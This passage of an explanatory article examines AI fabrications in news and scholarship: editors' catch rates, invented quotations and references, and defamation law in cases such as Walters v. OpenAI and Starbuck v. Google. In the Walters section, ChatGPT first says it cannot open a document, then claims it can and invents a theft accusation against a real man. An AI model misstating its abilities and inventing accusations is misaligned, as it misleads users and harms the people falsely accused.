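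Even if the figures are taken at face value, AI is not responsible for most of the errors in print. If both rates held for the whole collection, about 4,000 AI-labelled articles and 8,500 human-labelled ones would contain an error, leaving aside the mixed articles. The human-labelled total is higher because people still wrote the great majority of articles. A newsroom that checked only its AI-assisted copy would miss most of its errors.

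The main limitation of Russell and colleagues' study as evidence about editing is that they saw only finished articles. An editor may have removed four errors from a story and missed the fifth, or nobody may have read it at all. The similarity between their 41 percent and the 40 percent for ChatGPT and Gemini is a coincidence and doesn't show that editing achieves nothing, because the first figure is the share of newspaper articles with a factual error and the second is the share of chatbot answers with an unsupported statement.

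### An editor and five students

Wang, Lua and colleagues (2025) observed editing directly in *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools*. They ran a small newsroom for 14 weeks with five student journalists and an editor, who was a faculty member and one of the researchers. The students turned web articles into short TikTok videos in which they acted out the news as characters. They usually used ReelFramer, a tool built on GPT-4 that suggests characters and drafts a script. The students made 26 videos, and the editor published 16. The other ten were unfinished or abandoned, so they can't be counted as ten rejections.

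The editor noted the problems in the first version of each video. She attributed 11 of the 15 major problems, which required refilming the whole video, and 15 of the 19 minor ones to the AI tool. The students used the tool for 20 of the 26 videos, so it would be expected to account for most of the problems. When a student had edited a script drafted by the AI, the editor still attributed any mistakes in it to the AI. Surprisingly, the students had spoken these lines on camera. One script included the phrase "a little bird told me", an unusual way for a journalist to attribute a fact. When the editor asked the students why they had kept such phrases, they usually answered, "I guess it seemed OK."

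Few of these problems were false statements. The most common major problem was a tone so cheerful that the video felt like an advertisement, and other scripts were too long or had too few facts. The researchers list no invented quotations. This limits what the study can show about fabrications, because an editor can tell that a report on homelessness is too cheerful just by watching the video, whereas an invented quotation would not have stood out.

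Two professional television journalists then tried the tool and behaved much like the students. AI accounted for four of the six major problems in their videos and five of the eight minor ones. One journalist recorded a line about "training" railings. The editor wondered whether this was a local expression, and the journalist replied, "The AI said it; I thought it was a thing." Both learned quickly, and neither needed any edits on the third video.

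Writers do accept strange suggestions from AI, and a second person notices some of them. The study can't show how many the editor missed, because it lists only the problems she noticed.

### Doctors, radiologists and planted errors

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that gives professional editors, fact-checkers or proofreaders a set of articles, some with planted AI fabrications, and counts how many of the fabrications they find. The closest equivalents come from medicine.

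In a 2025 simulation, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit and send. Four of the drafts contained errors. The doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one doctor dealt with all four, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Epocrates reported in a summary that the doctors submitted 35 to 45 percent of the faulty drafts unchanged. Ninety percent of the doctors had called the drafts trustworthy.

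Researchers call it automation bias when people accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than the evidence warrants. A review article, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans, each shown with a suggestion that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but twelve of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified 80 percent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 percent to 46 percent.

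Editors could be better or worse than these doctors at catching errors. Finding mistakes is a large part of an editor's job, whereas the doctors in Biro's simulation mainly had to answer patients. But doctors can use their training to recognise bad medical advice, while an editor can't know from training what Scott Shambaugh wrote on his blog last week. Experience made the radiologists less gullible, but even the best of them were wrong about half the time when the suggestion was wrong, so editors are probably susceptible too. *Augmentation or erosion?* also raises the concern that fluent prose makes automation bias worse, but notes that none of the studies it covers tested this directly.

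Human review can work well, however. *For the record*, a review of software that writes up medical consultations, cites research in which clinicians' checks cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 percent to 7.8 percent. The clinicians probably did so well because they could compare the notes with their own memory of the conversations. Speech recognition also tends to produce garbled words, which are easier to notice than a fluent invention. Omissions were harder to find, since the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there.

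An editor with a reporter's draft is usually in a worse position than those clinicians because the editor wasn't at the interview. The reporter who was there is the best person to catch a misquotation. The Ars Technica reporter didn't have that advantage, because there was no interview, only a blog post they had last seen through a chatbot.

### Five rounds of editing, 26 bad quotations

Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth*, about how AI affects what people believe, had more editing than almost any newspaper article. In May 2026, when the book had been on sale for five days, Ben Mullin, a media reporter at *The New York Times*, asked about the source of a quotation it attributed to an anonymous researcher at DARPA, an American military research agency. Two days later the *Times* ran a front-page story about quotations in the book that AI had made up. The technology journalist Kara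 Swisher was among the people misquoted.

Rosenbaum (2026), in *I wrote The Future of Truth*, counts 26 faulty quotations in his book. The manuscript had been through five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes, and editors and proofreaders had challenged some of its citations. He says he wrote the book himself and used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine language, as the acknowledgements disclosed.

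By his account, dead links, false identifiers and quotations with no source were easy to spot, and somebody caught them. However, "some of the errors that read cleanly survived." Four thousand tracked changes are evidence of hard work on the prose, but an editor can make that many without opening a source.

Rosenbaum also writes that the AI "fixed" some quotations during the editing. He doesn't explain how, but a writer might copy a quotation correctly, ask a chatbot to polish the chapter, and get the quotation back with its wording slightly improved. If an editor had already checked the quotation, nobody would have a reason to check it again. Comparing quotations with their sources therefore has to be the last step, after any AI editing.

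This is one man's account of his own embarrassment, and he has an interest in stressing how thorough the editing was. He does accept responsibility for the errors. He doesn't report how many bad quotations the editors removed, so they may have caught two hundred or none. (He also asked ChatGPT about OpenAI's position on truth and printed the reply as a quotation, which was brave in the circumstances.)

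### References to papers that do not exist

Invented references are easier to count than invented quotations, because large databases list most of what scholars have published. In May 2026, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published an audit in *The Lancet* of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. About one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a work that didn't exist, up from one in 458 in 2025 and one in 2,828 in 2023, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

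beSpacific's *Fabricated citations* reproduces the method. Topaz's group took 97 million references that carried a PubMed number, an identifier from the main index of medical research. A program looked up each number and compared the paper it belonged to with the details in the reference. When the two didn't match, further filters, including a language model, set aside harmless slips such as shortened titles. The program searched four databases for whatever was left, and counted a reference as fabricated if it appeared in none of them. The group ended up with 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers.

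Three human reviewers checked a sample of 500 entries, which put the system's precision at 91 percent, so roughly one in eleven of the references it flagged may be genuine. The group did not measure how many fabrications the system missed, and it left out the 23 percent of references without a PubMed number, which include most references to books and websites. Practical Neurology notes that the audit couldn't determine the cause of the fabrications. Some may come from paper mills (businesses that sell fake research) or from authors who cheat on their own. AI is still the most likely explanation for most of the increase, given how steep it has been since 2023.

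Every one of these papers got past whatever review its journal gave it. Reviewers may be catching the same proportion of fabrications as before while authors send them far more, so these papers don't show that reviewers have become twelve times worse at their job.

AI researchers have also missed fabrications. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) studied 100 invented references in 53 papers from NeurIPS 2025, one of the field's leading conferences. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper. The list came from the company behind GPTZero, which sells a tool for finding such references. The company used the tool to scan 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers, and its staff confirmed each case by hand.

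Ansari, who sorted the references alone, judged 66 of them entirely invented. Another 27 mixed real and false details, such as real co-authors credited with a title they never wrote. Four carried a genuine identifier that led to a different paper, so a reviewer who clicked the link would have found real research and might have checked no further. Ansari argues that reviewers missed the fakes because the shortcuts they use fail when a fake combines several such features.

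That may be true of some of them, but one reference gave its author as "Firstname Lastname" and another credited John Smith and Jane Doe. Reviewers who don't look at the reference list can miss even obvious fabrications like these. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), which found invented references in around 300 papers from the ACL conferences on language technology, suggests that reviewers miss them because they have heavy workloads and little time. Both studies rely on accepted papers, so they leave out any submissions that reviewers rejected for invented references, which the conferences don't publish.

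Knowing the risks of publishing doesn't guarantee care either. The three editors of the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* published an editorial in their own journal in which at least nine of the 31 references were faulty or nonexistent. The publisher, Taylor & Francis, retracted the editorial after the editors could not explain the references, Retraction Watch reports.

### Reading for sense and comparing with the source

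Retraction Watch also reports on Jessica Waite, a hospital librarian in England. A colleague who couldn't find two papers cited in a medical article asked her for help. Waite opened the journal issues where the papers should have been, found different articles in their place, and concluded that the papers weren't real. She didn't need to know anything about bowel surgery, the article's subject.

An experienced editor reading for sense notices a sentence because it is clumsy, contradicts an earlier paragraph, or doesn't sound like the speaker. The invented Shambaugh sentences had none of these faults. A fabricated quotation may even read better than a real one, because real people ramble and a model can write exactly the line the article needs. Concentrating harder on the prose therefore makes such a quotation more convincing to an editor.

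Comparing the quotation with its source brings in information that the draft doesn't contain. It shows whether the words are on the blog, regardless of how well they read. Because the check only requires looking for the words, it takes little skill, and an intern with a browser could have done more for Rosenbaum's book than a sixth round of editing.

A partial check can be worse than no check if it reassures the editor. Clicking a link shows that a page exists, and searching for a name shows that the person exists, but neither shows that the person said the words. The editor has to find the quotation in the source and read the text around it, because even a genuine quotation can mislead if the speaker was summarising someone else's opinion. The attribution errors that Hagar and colleagues found were much like this.

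Some editors hope instead to recognise AI writing. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), by three of the researchers behind the newspaper audit, found that heavy users of the chatbot are accurate judges of whether AI wrote an article. But they did not seem to rely much on factual accuracy. They were good at recognising a style, and a chatbot's claims can be true or invented whether or not it writes in that style.

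Style is an especially poor guide to whether a quotation is authentic. Russell and colleagues found a *Calexico Chronicle* article that Pangram labelled human but that contained a quotation about a school grant that read like AI writing. Whoever supplied the statement had most likely used a chatbot to write it. The quotation would then be authentic, since the person did issue those words. An editor who cut everything that sounded like ChatGPT would remove many genuine press releases but miss a misquotation of a real speech in plain English.

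### A worked example

The risk of printing a fabrication depends on the share of quotations that somebody checks. Suppose, as an invented example, that an article contains ten quotations, each with an independent 3 percent chance of being fabricated. If nobody checks them, the chance that all ten are genuine is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74 percent, so the newspaper has about a 26 percent chance of printing at least one fabrication.

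Suppose an editor checks three of the ten quotations against their sources and has a 90 percent chance of catching each fabrication among them. On average, that removes only 27 percent of the article's fabrications (30 percent checked, times 90 percent caught). The table also includes an editor who reads all ten quotations to see whether they make sense and catches a third of the fabrications, roughly the doctors' success rate with their faulty drafts.

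| What the editor does | Average chance that a quotation is fabricated and gets through | Chance that the article prints at least one fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3% | 26% |
| Compares three of the ten with their sources, with 90% success | 2.2% | 20% |
| Reads all ten for sense and catches a third | 2% | 18% |
| Compares all ten with their sources, with 90% success | 0.3% | 3% |

Spot checks help little here because most of the fabrications are among the seven quotations that nobody checked. Checking the other three more carefully barely helps, because even a perfect check would only lower the risk to about 19 percent. An editor with limited time would do better to use fewer quotations. If the article has only three and the editor checks them all, the risk falls below 1 percent.

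The assumption of independence matters because a writer who took ten quotations from one chatbot summary may well have several bad ones, which makes a spot check more useful. If four of the ten are fabricated, an editor who checks three at random has an 83 percent chance of finding at least one, and would presumably then check the rest. If only one is fabricated, the chance is 30 percent. Both patterns occur in real cases. Vandermeersch's newsletters had dozens of false quotations across 15 posts, while 92 percent of the affected NeurIPS papers had just one or two invented references.

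Instead of choosing quotations to check at random, an editor can also start with those that are unusually apt or that the writer can't immediately source, and leave the mayor's remarks at a televised press conference for later. Still, Rosenbaum's experience suggests that editors who rely on suspicion mostly find errors that are easy to notice.

### Why scandals give no catch rate

Press coverage can make it seem that editors miss nearly everything, because a fabrication becomes a scandal only if an editor has missed it. Scandals therefore don't show what share of fabrications editors catch. A newspaper that received a hundred invented quotations last year and caught ninety would have printed ten, the same number as one that received ten and caught none, and outsiders couldn't tell the two apart.

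When editors catch a fabrication, there is usually no record of it, because an editor who deletes a dubious quotation has no reason to tell anybody. But Press Gazette mentions in its list of AI mistakes that commissioning editors sometimes catch fake journalists before publication, and a few of those editors have talked about it.

Many of the failures stay hidden too. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4 percent of the papers his group flagged remain uncorrected. Someone who relied on published corrections would have found only about 45 of the 2,810 papers. Newspapers may have a similar backlog. A false quotation attributed to Kara Swisher is likely to be exposed, because she has a large following and knows what she has said. A false quotation attributed to a retired teacher in a gardening article may go unnoticed, because the teacher may never see it or may not exist.

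Even the trend in scandals is hard to interpret. An increase could mean that writers use AI more, that editors check less, or that reporters such as Mullin have learned where to look.

A newsroom could measure its own catch rate by planting false quotations in drafts. It would tell the editors in general terms that it does this, and remove any they missed just before publication. Alternatively, two people could check the same drafts independently, with nothing planted. Suppose one finds 20 bad quotations and the other finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second person found half of the first person's 20, so the second person's 15 are probably about half of the total, which would be 30. Together they have found 25, so about five remain. The estimate will be too low if both people overlook the same plausible fabrications, which seems likely if they only read the drafts. It should be more accurate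 if both check the quotations against their sources.

### What software can check

When the source is a text, a program can search it for each quotation, as in the test by Zhang and colleagues. The number of quotations and the quality of the prose don't affect its accuracy. Such a program would have found the false sentences in less than a second if it had compared Edwards's draft with Shambaugh's post.

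References are even better suited to automatic checks. Topaz's group recommends that journals run these checks when authors submit papers, and Ansari wants conferences to require them. There seems to be no good objection, since experts should not have to spend time catching placeholder names like "Firstname Lastname".

Errors that a search can't expose are harder to catch. Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten published psychology papers and ran them through leading AI models and two commercial review tools, as reported in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* The best system found 71 and the worst 30. Together they found 93, because different systems tend to miss different errors, so a publisher gains a good deal by running more than one. The seven that all of them missed were passages Litvak had deleted, so software evidently has the same trouble with omissions as the clinicians did.

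Litvak did not measure false positives, the cases where a system flags something correct, which determine whether an editor can tolerate such a tool. In another invented example, 30 of 1,000 quotations are fabricated. A checker that catches 90 percent of the fabrications and wrongly flags 5 percent of the genuine quotations would flag about 76 quotations, only 27 of them fabricated. An editor who finds that most alarms are false may start to dismiss them. But at a minute each, checking the flagged quotations would take an hour and a quarter, against nearly 17 hours for all 1,000, so even a checker with this many false alarms would save most of the work.

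The opposite danger is that editors trust the tool too much. The radiologists learned to rely on their supposed assistant after ten correct answers, and an editor whose software has reported no problems for a month will probably stop opening sources. This matters less for an exact search, which is rarely wrong, than for a model that estimates whether a claim is well supported. A newsroom would benefit from a tool that shows the matching passage next to each quotation, so that the editor sees the evidence as well as the result.

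Software cannot check a quotation against a telephone call that nobody recorded. If there is a recording, an automatic transcript may still differ from the quotation because of a transcription error. A match also does not prove that the source is a real person.

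## Defamation law: the publisher who repeats and the developer whose model invented

Most of the AI fabrications that newspapers have printed gave nobody grounds to sue. The *Sun-Times* reading list credited novelists with books they hadn't written, and Shambaugh's invented quotations made him sound sensible. But an invented accusation can give someone grounds to sue. Suppose a local newspaper asks a chatbot to summarise a lawsuit, and the chatbot writes that the suit accuses a school treasurer of theft. The suit never mentions her, but the newspaper prints the claim. She can sue for defamation, and the court has to decide whether anyone owes her damages.

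### What the treasurer has to prove

A defamation plaintiff in the United States generally has to prove that the defendant made a false statement of fact about her, communicated it to someone else, was at fault, and caused harm, though the details vary by state.

The treasurer can easily prove that the newspaper's statement is false by comparing the article with the court file. If the article had only called her a poor treasurer, that would probably count as opinion. The statement must also concern a real person or organisation. An invented psychologist can't sue, but a real clinic that the psychologist falsely accuses of malpractice can.

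If the newspaper attributes the accusation to the headmaster, he may have a claim too, because readers will think that he accuses colleagues of crimes without evidence. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), a psychoanalyst complained that a journalist had attributed made-up, boastful quotations to him. The Supreme Court held that even a deliberate change to a speaker's words is not a knowing falsehood unless it materially changes the meaning. Many AI misquotations that would get a reporter fired, including most near-paraphrases, are therefore lawful.

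In defamation law, "publication" means communicating a statement to at least one person. A newspaper publishes to all its readers, but a chatbot's answer to a single user may also count.

Adding "according to ChatGPT" would not protect the newspaper. Under the republication rule, someone who repeats a defamatory statement is generally as liable as the original speaker. According to Crowell & Moring's *Can AI Defame?*, many states apply the rule even to "reposting". If a chatbot is not a speaker, the newspaper has repeated nothing, but it would then be the first to accuse the treasurer and would be no better off.

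American law makes exceptions for some kinds of repetition. It generally protects a fair and accurate report of a court document, even if the document's allegations are false, but a summary with an invented allegation isn't accurate. Courts in several states also excuse a newspaper that reprints a reputable news agency's story with no reason to doubt it. A newspaper that bought a supplement from King Features might try that defence. The defence would be much harder to use for text from a chatbot whose developer warns that it gets facts wrong.

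Many states presume that a false accusation of crime harms the person accused. The Constitution limits that presumption on matters of public concern, where a claimant who proves only negligence must show an actual injury, which can include humiliation and loss of standing in the community.

### When not checking is careless, and when it is reckless

The treasurer is a private person, so in most states she only has to prove negligence, meaning that the newspaper took less care than a reasonable publisher would have. If she were a senator, she would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. This standard is called "actual malice", though it does not require spite.

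A newspaper that prints an accusation of theft based on a chatbot's output, without checking the court file, is almost certainly negligent. The treasurer can show that the developer warned of errors and that checking the file would have taken minutes. If the newspaper promised in its AI policy to check AI material and didn't, she may also be able to use that policy against it.

Better models weaken her case less than one might expect. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot gets one accusation in 1,000 wrong and that each wrong accusation does $200,000 of damage. Printing an unchecked accusation does $200 of damage on average, while ten minutes with the court file costs the newspaper about $7 in wages. The check is worth the money until the error rate falls to roughly one in 30,000. Juries don't do this calculation, but it explains why a serious accusation calls for a check even when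 the tool is usually right.

AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), a think tank article, goes further and argues that journalists who depend on AI output would be acting both "negligently and recklessly". That seems right about negligence but too sweeping about recklessness, since a reporter can know that chatbots make mistakes and still sincerely believe a particular answer. The ruling that the article praises supports this distinction, because the judge refused to treat OpenAI's general knowledge that ChatGPT errs as awareness that one particular output was probably false. A newspaper sued by a senator could make the same argument.

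Specific warning signs make recklessness easier to prove. In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), the Supreme Court held that a publisher with obvious reasons to doubt a story can't rely on its claim to have believed it. One of the court's examples was a story based entirely on an unverified anonymous phone call. A reporter has at least as much reason for doubt when a chatbot replies that it can't open a document and then describes the document in detail. Courts can also treat a deliberate decision to avoid the truth as evidence of recklessness, for instance if an editor doesn't check the court file for fear that it will disprove the story.

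If the accusation is false and did harm, the likely results against the newspaper are these:

| What the newspaper did | Claim by a private person | Claim by a public figure |
|---|---|---|
| Read the court file and misunderstood a confusing passage | Uncertain | Very likely to fail |
| Relied on the chatbot and believed it | Likely to succeed | Likely to fail |
| Relied on the chatbot after it had replied that it couldn't open the file | Very likely to succeed | Has a good chance |
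| Printed the accusation again after the accused person had sent in the file | Very likely to succeed | Very likely to succeed |

The actual malice standard gives newsrooms an awkward incentive not to question AI answers. A reporter who never doubts an answer is better protected against a senator's lawsuit than one who doubts it and prints it anyway.

### Walters v. OpenAI: an accusation that nobody printed

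The first American defamation suit against an AI developer arose from a chatbot's summary of a real lawsuit. On 3 May 2023 the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued Bob Ferguson, then attorney general of Washington state. Frederick Riehl, who edited the gun news site AmmoLand and sat on the foundation's board, wanted a summary of the suit. The most detailed account of what he did next is in OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024). OpenAI's lawyers wrote it to win the case, but the judge accepted its main points.

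Riehl first pasted passages from the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then started a new conversation and gave it only the web address. This version of ChatGPT had no internet connection, and it replied that it couldn't read or retrieve documents. When Riehl entered the address again, ChatGPT apologised and produced a summary about embezzlement by the foundation's unnamed treasurer. Riehl asked whether it could read the document and gave the address a third time. It answered yes and identified the defendant as Mark Walters. Walters was a radio host and an old friend of Riehl's. When Riehl asked for the paragraph about Walters, ChatGPT supplied one.

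Riehl had the real complaint, and he knew that Walters had never been the foundation's treasurer. He searched for the accusation online, found nothing, and discovered that the case number ChatGPT gave belonged to an unrelated lawsuit. He asked about news reports, and ChatGPT replied that its knowledge ended in September 2021. He then telephoned Alan Gottlieb, the head of the foundation, who told him the story was "completely made up". Riehl never published the accusation. The next day he and Walters re-entered the same prompts, and neither could get ChatGPT to repeat it.

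OpenAI had warned Riehl several times. A line below the text box said that ChatGPT might give wrong information about "people, places, or facts". The terms of use, which he had accepted twice, told users to evaluate the accuracy of output, including by human review. Riehl also admitted that ChatGPT had given him "flat-out fictional" answers before.

Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025 without a trial. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) describes her three grounds, any one of which would have been enough to decide the case.

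The first concerned what the words meant to their reader. Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as fact, given the general warnings and ChatGPT's own statement that it could not open the link. She added that Riehl had not believed it. OpenAI concedes in a footnote to its brief that he at one point suspected ChatGPT had found some other lawsuit against Walters, in files that weren't public. He took up to an hour and a half to be sure the output was false, although he sat on the board of the organisation Walters had supposedly stolen from. A reporter without his contacts might well have taken longer, or given up checking and printed it.

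Walters also failed to prove fault. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a chatbot that it knew would invent things. Cason replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it had been, which is strict liability, not negligence. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors, and Walters offered no expert of his own. But *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard and so will nearly always meet it. Cason also found that Walters was a public figure on gun rights, so he had to prove actual malice. He had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI had reason to think this particular output was false.

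Walters conceded at his deposition that he had suffered no harm. He had also told friends about the "massive publicity" the case brought him. He could not claim punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction, which Georgia law requires.

### If Riehl had believed it

Cason's decision is a trial court's ruling on unusually weak facts, and other courts need not follow it. Much of it would not have applied if Riehl had believed ChatGPT and published the accusation on AmmoLand.

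AmmoLand would have faced a serious risk of liability if it had printed the accusation. Its readers would have seen an ordinary article, without the line under the text box or ChatGPT's message that it couldn't open the link, and could reasonably have taken the accusation as fact. Walters would still have had to prove actual malice, and a sincere belief in the story would have helped AmmoLand. But Riehl had the real complaint and had seen ChatGPT's message, so Walters would have had a good chance of proving recklessness. The treasurer, as a private person, would only have to prove that the newspaper was careless.

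A claim against OpenAI would also have improved, though less. A reader would have believed the fabrication, and it would probably have caused real damage. OpenAI could still have argued that Riehl was unreasonable to believe the output, and its evidence about the care it took would have been the same, because that care doesn't depend on what one user does afterwards. To win, a private claimant would need an expert to explain what OpenAI should have done differently. The expert could, for example, point out that ChatGPT correctly declined to summarise a document it couldn't open, then invented a summary when Riehl simply asked again, and might persuade a jury that a careful developer would have prevented that.

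The case leaves many questions about meaning and harm open, but its reasoning on fault would still be a serious obstacle. An article on Inforrm likewise argues that the real test will come with claims involving more reliance on AI and wider republication, including through the mainstream media.

### Starbuck v. Google: the claim that survived

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, had far more evidence of warnings to the developer, and his case got further in Delaware. He had previously brought and dropped a similar suit against Meta, Claims Journal reports. Against Google, he listed 22 false statements that he said the company's AI tools had made about him between 14 August and 17 October 2025, including accusations of rape and a story that he had shot a man in the leg. Google did not contend that any of them were true, but asked the court to dismiss the case before either side gathered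 evidence. Judge Meghan Adams refused on 24 July 2026 in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*.

At that stage, Delaware judges assume the claimant's factual allegations are true and ask whether he could conceivably win. This test is easier to meet than the one federal courts apply, and it explains much of the decision.

Google argued that Starbuck had failed to identify who had received the statements. He replied that his children and colleagues had received them, and that two other people had approached him about accusations they had read. He also cited an answer in which Google's AI said it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to believe a system he accused of constant falsehoods. Adams held that the number was at least possible. This was generous, since a chatbot may well have invented such an exact figure. The two people who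 approached him look like better evidence, although he will eventually have to produce them. Adams also noted that Delaware doesn't require the recipient to have believed the statement, so Riehl's disbelief might not have been decisive there.

Google's warnings to users did not help it at this stage. Starbuck had not mentioned them in the complaint, and Adams had no evidence of their wording or of which users saw them. She therefore left the question for later in the case, when Google may still win on it.

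The most important difference from Walters is that Starbuck had complained beforehand. In December 2023 he publicly alerted Google to falsehoods by its earlier chatbot, Bard. He also corresponded with a Google employee, who told him in February 2024 that she had tried and failed to help and had resigned. Google's legal department received two further letters from him, sent on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements. Adams had not seen the letters. She held that they might have identified the same falsehoods, and that the people responsible at Google might have known of them and done nothing. Starbuck must eventually prove that particular people had the required state of mind, because knowledge somewhere in a large company isn't enough.

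Surviving a motion to dismiss is weak evidence that a plaintiff will win. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Lets First AI Libel Case Go Forward* reports that Walters also survived one in January 2024, but he lost 16 months later. Google also conceded, only for the purposes of its motion, that an AI output can be defamatory, so Adams did not have to decide that question. Other claimants are suing too, including Wolf River. A federal court returned its case against Google to Minnesota's state courts in January 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel.

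### Can the developer blame the newspaper?

Google showed its output directly to the public. The developer behind the treasurer's story has a further defence, because a newspaper stood between its model and the readers. It can argue that it warned users, that its terms required them to check, and that the newspaper's decision to publish broke the chain between the output and the harm. (An American developer might also invoke Section 230, which protects websites from liability for content that others provide.)

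The argument about warnings is strongest against a claim over output that only the reporter saw. OpenAI's brief cites cases in which cautious wording stopped a statement from being defamatory, but the text in one of them was full of phrases such as "we believe" and "[w]e do not know". A standing notice under a text box is much less informative, because it appears beneath true and false answers alike. No newspaper could avoid libel claims by printing "may contain errors" under its masthead. The stronger warning in Riehl's case was ChatGPT's specific statement that it could not open the document he was asking about.

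The treasurer also never saw the warning, and neither did the newspaper's readers. The developer can use it as some evidence that it was careful, but it is also excellent evidence for her that the newspaper was not. If warnings were a complete defence, a developer could publish any number of inventions about her at no legal risk. Goldman's blog notes that lawsuits of this kind would then be "moot".

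The terms of use have a similar limitation. AEI quotes this clause from OpenAI's terms: "You must evaluate Output for accuracy". A newspaper that opened no court file has plainly failed to do that. The clause matters between OpenAI and the newspaper, but the treasurer never signed the agreement, so it can't take away her rights. The developer can still fairly argue that nobody who reads such a clause would think it was vouching for every sentence. The reply is that a company that knows many users ignore the clause can't count on it to prevent harm. In its brief, OpenAI mentions that Riehl used ChatGPT to help write first drafts of articles.

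That also weakens the claim that publication breaks the chain of causation. A later person's act generally doesn't relieve an earlier wrongdoer if it was foreseeable. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, applies this to defamation, holding the original publisher responsible for harm from repetition that it could reasonably have expected. A developer can expect that a journalist who asks its model to summarize a lawsuit may publish the answer. By 2026 developers could have known that hallucinations reached print, because newspapers had reported on such cases and had printed some hallucinations themselves.

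But foreseeability only determines whether the developer's conduct counts as a cause. The treasurer still has to prove fault. The developer could foresee errors in general but had no way of knowing that its model would invent a theft by her, which is the strongest point in its defense. The newspaper, by contrast, had the accusation in front of it, knew whom it would hurt, and could have opened the file.

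A complaint about a specific falsehood changes this. Suppose the treasurer sends the developer the court file and explains that its chatbot calls her a thief. If the chatbot repeats the accusation to a second newspaper a month later, the developer can no longer say it had no reason to suspect this output. If the developer ignored a clear complaint, it may even have been reckless.

Such complaints often come too late to help with a fabrication in the press. The treasurer usually learns of the accusation when she reads it in print, and the model may never produce it again, as Riehl and Walters found. A developer can block all answers about her to prevent a repetition, but that also removes true statements. As the law stands, the defence looks strong when a falsehood appears once in a reporter's conversation, and much weaker when the model keeps repeating it after a complaint.

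### Can the newspaper pass on the bill?

A newspaper that has paid the treasurer might try to recover some of the money from the developer. To sue for breach of contract, it would need to identify a promise that the developer had broken. A supplier that tells customers to check its output has not promised that the output is accurate. Standard software contracts also commonly cap the supplier's liability. For example, if the cap is one year's fees and the newspaper pays $12,000 a year, it can recover at most $12,000 of a $300,000 settlement.

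An indemnity, a contractual promise to cover someone else's losses, would be more useful. Large AI companies have offered business customers indemnities against some copyright claims. Defamation is a less attractive risk for them because it depends so much on whether the customer checks the model's output. A big publisher might negotiate an indemnity if it agreed to compare every accusation with its source, but a publisher that did this would seldom need the indemnity. A contract can also require the newspaper to cover the developer's costs if the treasurer sues them both.

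Without a contract, the newspaper could ask for contribution, which lets a liable party that has paid for a harm recover a share from another party liable for the same harm. In a state that divides liability by fault, if a court held the newspaper 80 percent responsible and the developer 20 percent, the newspaper could recover $60,000 of the $300,000 it paid. But the developer owes contribution only if it is also liable to the treasurer. The newspaper would have to prove that the developer was negligent, which Walters failed to do, and explain in open court why none of its staff had opened the file. Many states also deny contribution to someone who caused the harm intentionally, so a newspaper that knew the accusation was false might get nothing.

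Crowell & Moring suggest that a developer, too, could argue for a smaller share of responsibility by pointing to earlier publications in the training data as a source of the falsehood. That would help if the model had repeated an old rumour, but not in the treasurer's case, because nobody had accused the treasurer before.

In practice, the newspaper or its insurer will probably bear the cost of a printed accusation. A publisher that wants a different result has to negotiate it before buying the tool.

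### England and Germany are harder on newspapers

English law would make the treasurer's case against the newspaper easier. Section 1 of the Defamation Act 2013 would require her to show that the article had caused or was likely to cause serious harm to her reputation, but a printed accusation of theft would usually meet that test. She would not have to prove negligence, and the newspaper would have to prove that the accusation was true. An English politician would not have to prove actual malice either. The newspaper could argue that it reasonably believed publication was in the public interest, but a court would consider what it had done to check the accusation.

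Walters would probably have lost in England too, because only Riehl saw the accusation and he didn't believe it. Inforrm's article describes it as an open question who, if anyone, counts as the publisher of an AI-generated statement. The answer also affects whether an English newspaper could recover money from a developer, because the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 allows a claim for contribution only against someone who is also liable for the same damage.

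German courts have been more willing to hold AI companies responsible. In May 2026 a regional court in Munich granted a publishing house and one of its subsidiaries an interim injunction against Google (LG München I, 2026). Google's autocomplete had suggested searching for the publisher's shop together with the German word for "scam". That search produced an AI overview that began with "Yes" and accused the shop of dubious business practices. The overview cited a law firm's warning that didn't mention either company.

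The court treated the overview as Google's own statement, because Google had introduced the AI and controlled its algorithms. It rejected the argument that users know they should check the links. The possibility of disproving a statement doesn't normally excuse whoever made it, and the judges added that the overview would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. They relied partly on the lack of any indication that the overview might be unreliable, so the developer of a chatbot with a prominent warning might have a stronger defense.

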